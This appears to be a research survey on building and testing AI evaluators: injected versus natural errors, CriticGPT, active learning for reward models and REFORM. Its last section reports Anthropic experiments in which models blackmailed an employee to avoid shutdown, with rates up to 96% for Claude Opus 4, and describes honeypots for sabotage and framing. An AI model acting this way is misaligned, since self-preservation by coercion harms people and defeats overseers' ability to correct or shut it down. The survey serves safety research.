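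Injected errors can also change which failure modes appear hardest for judges. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), judges found most of the false findings injected into radiology reports but undercounted injected omissions when there was more than one. On errors that experts had marked in a different set of reports, the judges' counts matched the experts' about equally well for false findings and omissions. A developer who relied on the injected errors might therefore spend too much effort on omissions.

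Making injected errors resemble natural ones may not be enough for training, either. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that training a model on injected errors didn't teach it to correct itself, even though those errors covered nearly all of the model's own.

### Harmless mutants and false alarms

Equivalent mutants, which contain no real error, can make an accurate judge score lower than one that flags everything. If 10% of the mutants are equivalent but stay in the count, a perfect judge scores 90% and a judge that flags everything scores 100%. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5% to 20% of program mutants are equivalent, and no general procedure can identify them all. Delcourt and colleagues inspected 79 difficult cases among their diagrams and found 10 in which the change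 had done little harm. Removing a superfluous class even improves a diagram.

A developer can require proof that an altered program behaves differently from the original. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) keeps a surviving mutant only if a language model can write, within eight attempts, a test that the intended program passes and the mutant fails. This probably discards some mutants with subtle faults along with the equivalent mutants. For an altered proof, the corresponding evidence could be a counterexample to the changed step, and for an altered agent run, a written rule that the run now breaks.

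Mutants that are too easy to catch also inflate a score. Kiele and colleagues showed language models a program's existing tests and asked them to write a bug the tests would miss. On one benchmark, 88% of the attempts passed those tests but failed a much larger hidden set, compared with 12% when the models couldn't see the tests. A developer could show a model the errors a judge already catches and ask for harder ones of the same type. The harder errors would help find the judge's weaknesses, but its score on them would no longer estimate its recall on ordinary errors.

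False alarms need their own measurement, on clean originals and preferably on harmless edits too. Ghafouri made 60 edits of this kind, such as reordering fields or adding a zero after a decimal, and they changed the judges' verdicts little. Even a low false-alarm rate matters when faults are rare. If p is the share of outputs that are faulty, R the recall and F the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are correct is

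pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

If a judge flags 85% of faulty outputs and 3% of sound ones, 60% of its flags are correct when one output in 20 is faulty, but only 22% are correct when one in 100 is.

Few of these test sets contain enough clean examples to measure F that precisely. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, between 55% and 100% of its alarms would be correct. A thousand clean runs without a false alarm would raise the 55% to about 92%.

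## OpenAI's code critic and the bugs people wrote for it

Developers can use injected errors to train a judge, as well as to test one. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a code critic based on GPT-4, mostly on programs in which people had deliberately inserted bugs. Their work is an early, well-documented example of designing failures into an evaluator's training data.

### How contractors made the bugs

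The programs came from the pipeline OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The team kept answers in which at least half the lines were Python. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience then added subtle bugs and described each one as if they had caught it in a code review. They also ran the current critic on the altered code three times and checked that it missed each bug at least once. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, but the bugs became noticeably harder for both critics and the research team to find. The team updated the critic twice during collection, so contractors wrote many bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT.

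The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three written by language models and one made up of the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor also scored whether each critique caught the inserted bug, missed another serious problem, invented a bug or raised a trivial issue. The team trained a reward model on the overall rankings and used it to train the critic.

The finished system also searches for good critiques when it is in use. It makes the critic quote more passages from the answer and comment on each, then picks the critique with the highest total of its reward score plus a bonus for each quoted passage. A larger bonus makes the critiques more thorough but also increases the number of false claims.

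A critic trained on edited code might learn to recognise editing instead of bugs. To check for obvious giveaways, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. Small models did poorly, which suggests that the edits left no simple trace. Larger models did better, but that may be because they were better at finding bugs.

### Results on inserted and natural bugs

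The team tested the critic on held-out inserted bugs and on natural ones. On inserted bugs, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, they preferred the model's critiques 63% of the time, with a standard error of about 2 points, even though people had spent a median of about 50 minutes on each human critique.

The critic's smaller lead on natural bugs doesn't show how much skill it lost there, because people do better on that set too. That set contains only bugs that a person had already noticed, so it leaves out the ones raters missed, where a critic would be most useful.

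The paper's appendix reports that, without the search step, CriticGPT did better relative to ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues say it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs. On natural bugs, it could even be less thorough than ChatGPT, which had never had this training. A critic can apparently get worse at catching types of error that are rare in its training data, even when the topic stays the same. However, the paper doesn't break down the results by type of error, and it gives two other reasons for the lower thoroughness. The critic had become more cautious in general, and it had received less training compute than ChatGPT. The search step made it more thorough on both sets of bugs.

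Training on inserted bugs helped with natural ones overall. CriticGPT without search caught more natural bugs and made fewer false claims than a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training.

### Training without the inserted bugs

McAleese and colleagues also trained some critics only on critiques of unaltered code. These critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. GPT-4 did the scoring instead of people, and the paper gives no figures for this result.

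The team suspects that inconsistent rankings caused this result. Without a known bug to refer to, contractors often disagreed about which critique was better, and the reward model learned from their rankings. The result therefore doesn't prove that designed failures provide useful variety.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose one critique really is better, and each rater independently picks it with probability q. Two raters then agree with probability

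A = q² + (1 − q)², which rearranges to (2q − 1)² = 2A − 1.

The number of ratings a reward model needs grows roughly as 1/(2q − 1)², or 1/(2A − 1). Raising agreement from 55% to 70%, for example, would help about as much as collecting four times as many ratings.

Removing the inserted bugs also meant that the critic trained on fewer errors, because many unaltered answers have no serious flaw. The remaining training set may have been much smaller too, since inserted bugs made up most of the data. A cleaner test would compare natural bugs that have written descriptions, like those in the team's second test set, with an equal number of inserted bugs, so that raters would have a reference in both conditions.

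### Problems in answers rated flawless

To see whether the critic worked on other topics, the team ran it on a large set of ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". Whenever the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers.

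The two percentages describe different groups of answers. The 24% applies only to answers the critic had flagged, and a useful critic should flag the worse ones. That figure is closer to the share of alarms that are correct than to recall. If the critic flagged 10% of the answers, it would uncover 2.4 serious problems per 100 answers, fewer than the 6 a second reviewer would report by reading everything. It would have to flag 25% to match the reviewer. The paper doesn't report what share the critic flagged.

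The reviewers of flagged answers had also read a critique that argued for a lower rating, which may have wrongly persuaded some of them. Showing other reviewers the same answers without the critiques would measure that effect.

Even so, the critic evidently found real problems outside code. It's harder to tell how much of this ability came from the bug training, because GPT-4 already knew about many subjects and the reward model had also learned from ordinary ChatGPT comparisons. The team also didn't report the same test with ChatGPT as the critic.

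The same paper describes a failure much closer to the training topic. Contractors saw a right and a wrong solution to a hard programming-competition problem and had to choose the right one. An early version of the critic, without search, did not help them significantly. The team had needed many attempts to get a correct solution to each problem, and a single critique couldn't find the errors in the wrong solutions. So the critic could find problems in new subjects but gave little help with harder errors in code.

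### The right errors in the wrong places

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of tests for hallucination (fluent but false or unsupported text), explains why it matters that inserted bugs differ from natural ones, as McAleese and colleagues noted. Synthetic errors reflect the procedure that produced them, so a detector's score on them may not carry over to natural errors. The paper also describes "semi-natural" errors, which a model makes on its own under conditions that researchers set up to make errors likely. One benchmark, for example, withholds the text that a model needs to answer a question.

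*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* helps explain why even well-matched errors can fall short. The researchers trained small models to solve four-digit multiplications and 4 × 4 Sudokus step by step. In a fifth of the training solutions, they inserted one to four wrong steps, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step.

For multiplication, the researchers checked how well the injected errors matched natural ones. They collected 100 natural errors per model and drew 10,000 injected errors at the same point in each solution. The injected errors included the exact natural error 95% to 99% of the time. The table shows how often the trained models recognised each kind of error. The natural errors in the table came from versions of the same models trained only on correct solutions.

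| Model and task | Injected errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

A poor match could explain the Sudoku result, since the researchers measured it only for multiplication. But the injector reproduced 99% of Gemma's multiplication errors, and Gemma still recognised only a fifth of the natural ones.

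The likely reason is that the injector picked steps at random, while a model makes errors at the steps that are hard for it. A model that adds a column incorrectly may make the same mistake when checking its work. When Qwen failed to correct a natural multiplication error, it repeated the same wrong step a quarter of the time. A dataset can therefore include every kind of error a model makes but omit the situations in which the model makes them.

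Correcting one's own work is a different task from judging someone else's. An evaluator often shares the blind spots of the model it judges, though it doesn't have to. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same pretrained model, and three of the four models that Dekoninck and colleagues tested were worst at judging their own proofs.

The training method may matter too. The self-correction experiments used supervised learning, in which the model imitates written examples. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports better results from reinforcement learning with synthetic errors. When the conversation contained an assistant's earlier mistakes, models trained this way were 43% more accurate, in relative terms, than models given the same kind of training without errors. Their task was to answer correctly despite the mistakes, which again differs from judging an output.

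### Injected and natural errors compared as training data

Evaluators trained on injected errors can catch natural ones, though sometimes with many false alarms. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes detectors trained on false claims that a language model had inserted into scientific peer reviews. The researchers also searched 1,161 real reviews by hand and found 20 genuine cases. One detector caught all 20, but with so few cases, that result is consistent with a true recall as low as 83%. It also flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews, or about 250 false alarms, so only about 7% of its flags were correct.

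*HalluGen* (2025) trained a detector on restored images with injected false details. Its AUC was 0.91 on injected details that contradicted the original measurements, 0.77 on injected details that fitted them, and 0.73 on the outputs of real restoration systems. The apparent loss on natural errors is therefore 0.18 or 0.04, depending on which injected details are used for comparison.

Neither experiment trained a second detector on natural errors for comparison. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) did so in *OS-Oracle*, using critics that check each action of a computer-using agent before the agent takes it. They injected errors by altering correct recordings by rule, for instance by repeating a click, ending the task too early, or choosing the wrong button. One critic learned from 50,000 of these errors and another from 50,000 actions that GPT-4o had judged wrong. Both also saw the same number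 of correct actions.

The test had 738 actions proposed by a model and labelled by people. Accuracy alone does not show what changed, but accuracy and the published F1 scores together give the counts below, assuming that F1 treats correct actions as the positive class.

| Critic | Accuracy | Correct actions passed | Wrong actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.3% | 302 | 128 |
| 50,000 natural errors, labelled by GPT-4o | 55.4% | 339 | 70 |
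| 50,000 injected errors | 60.0% | 334 | 109 |
| Full injected data, supervised | 63.1% | 341 | 125 |
| Full injected data, then reinforcement learning | 68.0% | 316 | 186 |

Injected errors beat natural ones by 4.6 points, or 34 actions. Wu and colleagues attribute this to wrong labels in the natural set, which is plausible because GPT-4o was right only 62.2% of the time on the same test. The experiment therefore compares injected errors with fairly reliable labels to natural errors with poor ones. McAleese and colleagues' ablation has a similar problem, since their natural errors came without reference bugs. In both cases, injected errors may do better because the researchers know what is wrong, rather than because of the errors themselves.

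The counts also show that supervised training on injected errors mostly taught the critic to pass more actions. Even with the full set of about 150,000 errors, it caught no more wrong actions than before. Only reinforcement learning on the same data raised the number it caught, from 125 to 186. This agrees with the contrast between the self-correction experiments and *Pigeonholing*, although reinforcement learning also gave the critic three more passes through the data.

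### Natural errors with reliable labels

A developer can sometimes get both natural errors and reliable labels. In Sonwane, White and colleagues' *BugPilot* (2025), an AI agent adds a feature to an existing program, and whenever this breaks one of the program's tests, the result becomes a bug for training. The bug is unintentional, but the failing test proves that it exists. For comparison, the researchers also told the agent to insert bugs deliberately.

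They used the bugs to train models that repair code, not evaluators. They trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model, one on about 1,200 worked solutions to accidental bugs and the other on about 1,200 worked solutions to deliberate bugs. The accidental bugs raised the model's success rate on 500 real repair tasks from 49.9% to 51.9%, a gain of about ten tasks, while the deliberate bugs left it at 49.9%. In a 14-billion-parameter model, supervised training on the accidental bugs gave no gain.

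Accidental bugs were spread more evenly over types, while most deliberate ones involved shared data or stored state. But the instructions for deliberate bugs had suggested those kinds, so the prompt partly explains the narrow range. The accidental bugs were also harder, with Claude Sonnet 4 fixing 41% of them compared with 55% of the deliberate ones. The experiment can't separate the benefit of variety from that of difficulty or naturalness.

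McAleese and colleagues had proposed another solution, training a model to insert subtle errors that resemble its own. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried a similar method for mathematical reasoning in *SPC*. One model changes a correct step into a wrong one, and a critic judges the result. To check that the change matters, another model repeatedly finishes the solution from both versions of the step. The change counts only if this model succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. The model that inserts the error wins if the change passes this test and the critic misses it.

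The critic had already learned from natural errors labelled by people. Two rounds of this game raised its average score on ProcessBench, a set of natural reasoning steps, from 70.8% to 77.7%. On DeltaBench, which contains longer reasoning by other models, its average recall on correct and wrong steps rose from 54.9% to 60.5%. That gain came entirely from accepting more correct steps. Recall on correct steps rose from 45.9% to 68.2%, while recall on wrong steps fell from 64.0% to 52.8%. Wang and colleagues' evaluator of Lean translations also improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms. Chen and colleagues didn't run the same reinforcement learning on an equal number of natural errors, so we can't tell from their results which source of errors is better.

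OpenAI has since built a code reviewer for everyday use. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), the team writes that CriticGPT influenced its methods but suited simpler tasks and wasn't practical to deploy. The new reviewer can read a whole codebase and run programs, and its developers accepted somewhat lower recall to get fewer false alarms. When they let it reason less, its recall on known bugs fell faster for code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, than for code written by people. The reviewer and Codex are the same underlying model, so shared blind spots may explain this. The two sets of bugs may also differ in difficulty, and both contain only problems that people had already confirmed.

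## Choosing what to label from the evaluator's own mistakes

Writing subtle bugs takes skilled people, but language models make natural errors at almost no cost, so labelling is the main expense of using natural errors. Many labels barely improve the evaluator because it already judges those outputs correctly. Active learning uses the evaluator's current scores to choose which outputs to label next. OpenAI did this in 2023 for an evaluator of mathematical solutions and released the labels as a dataset called PRM800K.

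### Step labels and convincing wrong answers

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared two kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model learns from one label for the whole solution, usually based on whether the final answer is correct. A process reward model learns from a label on each step. A generator based on GPT-4 wrote solutions with one step per line, and people marked each step positive, negative or neutral. Neutral was for ambiguous cases, such as a valid but unhelpful step.

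Labellers stopped at the first negative step. In one problem, a fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator x. The steps x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 and 5x = 6x − 14 are correct. If the next step were x = 7 instead of x = 14, the labeller would mark it negative and stop. This saves work, but leaves any different kind of error later on unlabelled.

In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, people spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions, and 85% of the solutions were correct. The team then switched to what they called convincing wrong-answer solutions. A solution is convincing if the current process reward model gives it a high score, which is the product of its estimates that each step is correct:

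S = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

If a solution's final answer is wrong, at least one step is bad, so a high score means that the evaluator missed an error. Multiplying the step scores also favours short solutions. Five steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.90, and twenty give 0.67, so errors in long solutions are less likely to reach the labellers.

The team collected these solutions in ten rounds and retrained the evaluator after each one.

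| | First phase | Ten later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions with a correct final answer | 85.1% | 13.2% |
| Steps labelled correct | 58.6% | 74.1% |

Most of the solutions were wrong, but labelling them by step still kept plenty of good examples in the data. Lightman and colleagues thought an outcome model trained only on these solutions would have problems because so few were correct.

The process model learned from about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. It then picked the best of many candidate solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and 78.2% of its picks had the right answer. It clearly outperformed an outcome model trained on about ten times as many solutions.

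### How much the selection helped

Human labels were too expensive for a controlled test of the selection method, so Lightman and colleagues ran the test on smaller models, with the large process model as the labeller. They trained a small "selector" on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more for each. Of the solutions they chose for labelling, 80% were the wrong answers that the selector rated most convincing. The other 20% were the most convincing of the remaining solutions, right or wrong, which kept the set from being too one-sided.

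They compared the slopes of lines fitted to the results and estimated that this selection was 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions at random. A developer would need about 38% as many labels for the same performance. But the selected solutions were wrong more often than random ones and also harder to judge, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. ProofVerifier's ablation has a similar problem. Testing a third set, with 80% of its solutions drawn at random from those with wrong answers, would separate the two effects. The paper also doesn't break down the gain by type of error.

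The benefit seemed to shrink in the largest set, which took 200 of the 1,000 solutions to each problem. Lightman and colleagues suggest that taking so much of the pool left too little diversity. The rule also requires 160 wrong answers per problem at that size, but a generator that solves a problem 90% of the time would supply only about 100.

They also tried retraining the selector on all the labels collected so far before choosing more. The process was unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the resulting evaluators were no better. They still expected some form of retraining to help, but had no evidence that it would. The ten rounds of human labelling also used retraining, and nobody ran them without it for comparison.

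### Three rules that need no answer key

Most outputs have no final answer to check. Active learning has several rules for choosing among outputs whose quality is unknown.

Uncertainty sampling labels the outputs that the evaluator is least sure about. If p is its probability that an output is good, the rule picks the largest values of

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which peaks at p = 0.5.

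The k-center rule ignores p and looks for outputs unlike anything already labelled. It uses z(x), the evaluator's activations just before its final layer, and picks the output with the largest

d(x) = the smallest distance from z(x) to z(s), over all labelled examples s.

Each pick then counts as labelled, so the next one has to be far from it too.

BADGE, which Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, combines the two ideas. It treats the evaluator's own verdict ŷ (1 for good, 0 for bad) as the correct label and calculates the gradient, which describes how training on that label would change the final layer. For a yes-or-no evaluator with a single output, the gradient is

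g(x) = (p − ŷ) z(x).

A confident verdict makes p − ŷ small, so the gradient is short. The gradient's direction depends on the activations. BADGE then chooses examples whose gradients are far apart, drawing each new one with probability proportional to the squared distance between its gradient and the nearest gradient already chosen.

Suppose a developer can label only two of the six proofs below. The activations have two coordinates, and p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is the second coordinate. The labelled data are a sound proof at (0, 4) and a flawed one at (0, −3).

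| Proof | z | p | d | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: missing case | (2.0, −0.1) | 0.48 | 3.5 | (0.95, −0.05) |
| B: near-copy of A | (2.1, −0.1) | 0.48 | 3.6 | (1.00, −0.05) |
| C: circular argument | (−2.0, −0.4) | 0.40 | 3.3 | (−0.80, −0.16) |
| D: sound, odd notation | (−5, 3) | 0.95 | 5.1 | (0.24, −0.14) |
| E: invented theorem | (6, 4) | 0.98 | 6.0 | (−0.11, −0.07) |
| F: false lemma | (0.5, 4) | 0.98 | 0.5 | (−0.01, −0.07) |

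Uncertainty sampling picks A and B, so the second label adds almost nothing. The k-center rule picks E and then D. This finds the invented theorem but uses a label on a sound proof that the evaluator already passes. If BADGE starts with B, which has the longest gradient, it has a 54% chance of picking C next and almost no chance of picking A.

### Confident misses

The evaluator passes both E and F with 98% confidence, although both are flawed. Uncertainty sampling will not select them unless training on other examples lowers that confidence. BADGE could pick one by chance, but a real pool may contain thousands of confident verdicts, all with gradients near zero. Once BADGE has picked one of these, it is unlikely to pick the others, because their gradients are so close to the first one's.

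The k-center rule finds E because E's activations are unusual. F has nearly the same activations as a sound proof, so the rule ranks it last. F may be the more typical case, because a decisive error changes a text's embedding so little. The unfamiliarity detectors tested on MOOD have the same weakness.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, show both the benefit of uncertainty sampling and its blind spot. Their process reward model has several output heads on one shared network, each with its own estimate that a step is correct. If μ is the mean of these estimates and σ their standard deviation, a solution goes to the labeller (a larger language model) only if some step, up to the first one predicted to be wrong, has

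max(μ, 1 − μ) < 0.95 or σ > 0.005.

With half the labels from a pool of 100,000 solutions, this method reached an F1 score of 67.3% on ProcessBench, matching training on the whole pool. It beat random selection with the same number of labels by 3.3%. Duan and colleagues chose the thresholds using results on the same benchmark, but most of the other settings they tried also beat random selection.

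The method saves labels on average. But a solution is never labelled if every head confidently passes a bad step and none is in doubt about the rest. The average score doesn't show whether particular kinds of error were missed this way. The team later applied the method to more than a million further solutions and discarded about 40% of them.

### Uncertainty and diversity with equal budgets

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compared eight selection rules for reward models that learn which of two responses is better. They gave each rule the same number of labels, and repeated the comparison with responses from three language models on two datasets. If δ is the difference between two responses' activations and p the predicted chance that one beats the other, three of the rules are:

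| What the rule favours | Score to maximise |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | Sum of H(p) |
| Spread only | det(Σ δδᵀ) |
| Both (D-optimal) | det(Σ p(1 − p) δδᵀ) |

The determinants are larger when the selected examples are more spread out, as with geometric diversity. The D-optimal rule and a variant that also accounts for earlier labels performed best and were the most stable. This is fairly direct evidence that combining uncertainty with diversity works better than using either alone, although the labels came from existing reward models rather than people.

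The D-optimal rule still gives confident verdicts little weight. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.02 at p = 0.98, so a pair at p = 0.98 contributes as much as a pair at p = 0.5 only if its difference in activations is 3.6 times as long.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that rules based on spread waste labels on pairs whose order is already clear. They rank pairs by

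remaining uncertainty = D − |m|,

where m is the estimated difference in reward and D the margin of error. A pair with m = 4 and D = 2 scores −2, because even the low end of the range favours the same response. A pair with m = 0.1 and D = 0.5 scores 0.4 and goes to the labeller first. Their theoretical guarantees assume that preferences follow a simple function of the features the reward model uses. If those features don't register a kind of flaw, the model can be confidently wrong about it, and this rule will leave the pair unlabelled.

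In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) recommend nearly the opposite, choosing pairs of responses with a large predicted gap in quality. Their two rules for choosing such pairs, applied to responses from 30 language models, outperformed random selection and a rule based only on uncertainty, both for reward models and for language models trained on the data. The two rules matched or beat earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the labels. Pairs that differ clearly may be easier for the labeller, here a language model, to judge correctly.

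The best rule also depends on how many examples have already been labeled. Ash and colleagues often found that diversity helped more in early rounds and uncertainty in later ones. On complex data, the k-center rule could be worse than random selection if the network's activations weren't yet informative. The differences between rules can be modest for image or text classifiers. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) reports one comparison with final accuracies of 61.9% for random selection, 63.4% for least confidence, 64.0% for k-center and 64.6% for BADGE.

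Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024), in *Uncertainty Herding*, warn that most active learning methods can do much worse than random selection when labels are few. This matters for rare failure modes because an evaluator may have 100,000 labels in total but only ten for a particular failure. A selection method that suits the whole dataset may therefore be wrong for that failure.

Random selection is sometimes hard to beat even with more labels. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied language models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Selecting prompts by uncertainty gave almost no improvement over random selection and made each round of selection and training take about 20 times as long. The paper didn't test selection for diversity.

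Human labels may reduce the advantage further. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used crowdsourced preferences in one of its tests of reward models for simulated control tasks, and none of the active methods beat its random counterpart in that test. One possible reason is that people also disagree most about close comparisons, so uncertainty sampling would collect the least reliable labels.

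These comparisons show which rules raise average performance, but not which find more kinds of error, because none of them counts the failure modes in the selected data.

### Replacing the final-answer check

Choosing convincing wrong answers avoids the blind spot of uncertainty sampling because the check on the final answer doesn't depend on the evaluator. But even in mathematics, this check passes solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Lightman and colleagues attribute one of their results to such solutions: in their smaller experiments, outcome models learned more from the large process model's judgments than from final-answer checks.

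When there is no known answer to check against, a developer can have people audit a random sample of the outputs that the evaluator passes confidently. If 0.5% of these are bad, the audit needs about 200 labels for each miss it finds, and about 600 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. For a failure that makes up only 0.1% of confident passes, the same chance requires about 3,000 labels. By comparison, nearly every convincing wrong answer is a miss. The auditors must also be able to recognise the errors.

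*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) compares two ways of deciding when to pay for an expensive rating alongside a cheap one. One buys the expensive rating with the same probability for every input, while the other varies the probability with the input. Both keep the probability above zero, which makes it possible to find confident misses. A developer could label half of the uncertain outputs and 1% of the confident ones. To estimate how common each kind of miss is, they would count each miss found in the confident group 100 times and each miss found in the uncertain group twice.

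Another option is to label outputs on which two evaluators disagree, though someone still has to decide which evaluator is right. Suppose the first evaluator misses 100 errors and the second catches 80% of errors in general. If their mistakes are independent, the second will flag about 80 of the 100. If they share blind spots, it might flag only 30. Shared blind spots are a real risk for similar evaluators, such as Feng and colleagues' group of guards or Duan and colleagues' output heads, which share a network. Evaluators that work differently, such as Ghafouri's language-model judges and rule-based checker, are more promising.

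A developer can also create the errors, as CriticGPT's contractors and Chi and Wang did, and so know from the start that they are errors. The developer can then select the ones that the evaluator passes most confidently, but only from the kinds of error that someone thought to create.

### REFORM: generating outputs that the evaluator misjudges

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use a reward model to guide the search for its own errors. Their method, REFORM, needs no list of failure modes. It starts with two language models, one trained to give the responses people prefer and another trained on the same data with the preferences reversed. Instead of checking the responses, they assume that the first model's are good and the second's are bad.

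To create a miss, the reversed model proposes its five most likely next word-pieces. REFORM adds the word-piece w that maximises

r(x, y + w) + α ln π(w | x, y),

where r is the reward for the partial response, π is the probability that the reversed model gives to w, and α controls how much fluency counts. Repeating this produces a supposedly bad response with a high reward. To create a false alarm, REFORM uses the other model and looks for low rewards instead. (The published formula for that case adds the fluency term while minimising the total, which would favour unlikely words, so the sign is presumably a misprint.)

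Pathmanathan and Huang generate variants of the responses in the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which are those the reward model ranks correctly with the most confidence. Uncertainty sampling would select these pairs last. A variant counts as a failure if it is bad but scores above the original good response, or good but scores below the original bad one.

On Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless dataset, the new pairs increased the training set from 42,537 to 46,790. That is about 10%, or two new pairs for each one selected. The way the team used them mattered a great deal, as these results on a second dataset, PKU Beavertails, show:

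| Reward model | Unaltered pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Original | 68.75% |
| Retrained from scratch on old and new pairs | 67.01% |
| Original, then fine-tuned on new pairs only | 51.51% |
| Same, with a penalty for changing its activations | 52.32% |

Guessing would score 50%, so further training on the failures alone removed almost all of the model's ability. Retraining on everything lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points, about nine of the 512 test pairs, which could be due to chance.

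Pathmanathan and Huang tested the retrained models by making responses wordier, repeating or misspelling harmful words, or putting them in capitals. The retrained models were more robust on average, though slightly worse on capitals. They were also more robust than models trained with a rival method that expanded the Helpful–Harmless data to 340,296 pairs. But as the paper defines this test, it alters only the good responses, so it measures protection against false alarms, not whether altered bad responses still get past the reward model.

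For comparison, the team also tried attribute-based generation, in which a language model rewrites a response to make it better or worse in one named respect. REFORM found many good responses that the reward model scored too low, while attribute-based generation and random rewording rarely did. REFORM was no better than the alternatives at finding misses, which are bad responses scored too high. It found more misses when it could choose from ten or more word-pieces, but the text became less readable.

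Some of the generated labels are doubtful. One user asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank, and the original preferred answer suggests glitter. REFORM's variant of that answer is supposed to be good too, but it is a rambling refusal with garbled words, which the reward model scores at −3.6. The automatic check that a variant still belonged to its class was based on harmfulness, so a harmless but nearly useless answer could pass. Training on such a pair may teach the reward model to overlook a real fault.

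The published examples mostly involve odd spelling, capitals or wordiness, which suggests a narrow range of failures. Pathmanathan and Huang note that REFORM finds examples of failure but not the reasons for them, so a developer would have to sort the examples to learn how many failure modes they contain. They also didn't train a reward model on the attribute-based failures, so it's unknown which method's examples improve an evaluator more.

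## Anthropic's safety training and the proposal for a coverage map

Most of the methods so far improve an evaluator by giving it more kinds of failure to learn from. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that good reasoning in the training responses mattered more than a close match to the failure they wanted to remove. They trained Claude, an Anthropic AI model of the kind that evaluators oversee, so their results apply to evaluators only by analogy.

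In one of the fictional scenarios that prompted the work, Claude handles a company's email and learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models responded with blackmail. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, gives a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools.

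### The same requests in more varied settings

One of their experiments separates variety of topic from variety of form. The original training tasks covered many topics, but most had the same form, with a harmful request or a jailbreak in the user's message and little or no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The team kept the users' messages unchanged, added definitions of tools that were never useful for the task, and wrote longer and more varied system prompts. Some of these prompts described a situation that supposedly made it acceptable to help with the harmful request.

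The team then trained a model by reinforcement learning on several mixes of the two versions. They tested it on honeypots, scenarios that give the model an opportunity to misbehave, in this case by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Scores improved faster when the mix included the altered tasks. Kutasov and colleagues call the effect small but significant.

Embeddings of the users' messages would be identical for the two versions, so a diversity measure based on them would not detect the change that helped. But the new system prompts also made some tasks harder, since the model had to resist an excuse as well as a request. The experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of variety, or the effect of the tools from that of the system prompts.

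A developer could try the same easy change on an evaluator by adding unused tools to familiar examples, both safe and unsafe. MOOD's guards caught almost none of the false reports about tools, perhaps partly because the conversation format was new to them. Measuring recall again after the change would show how much of the problem was the format.

### Close matches, better reasons and ethical advice

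Kutasov and colleagues also tried training Claude Sonnet 4 directly on scenarios like those in the test. They generated about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude could reach its goal unethically, for instance by sabotaging a competing AI, and used a language model to keep only those in which Claude declined to do so. The table gives the average misbehaviour rate on the three honeypots. Tokens are pieces of words.

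| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, opportunity declined | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with better reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

To get better reasoning, the team told Claude to think carefully about its role, oppose deception and respect established rules, then removed these instructions before training. Claude declined the unethical option in both the old and new responses, but reasoned more about why in the new ones.

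In the advice set, the user faces the dilemma. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act more often without human approval. Claude weighs speed against the risk of blackouts, suggests different rules for reversible and irreversible actions, and leaves the decision to the people responsible. Training on 3 million tokens of such conversations matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test.

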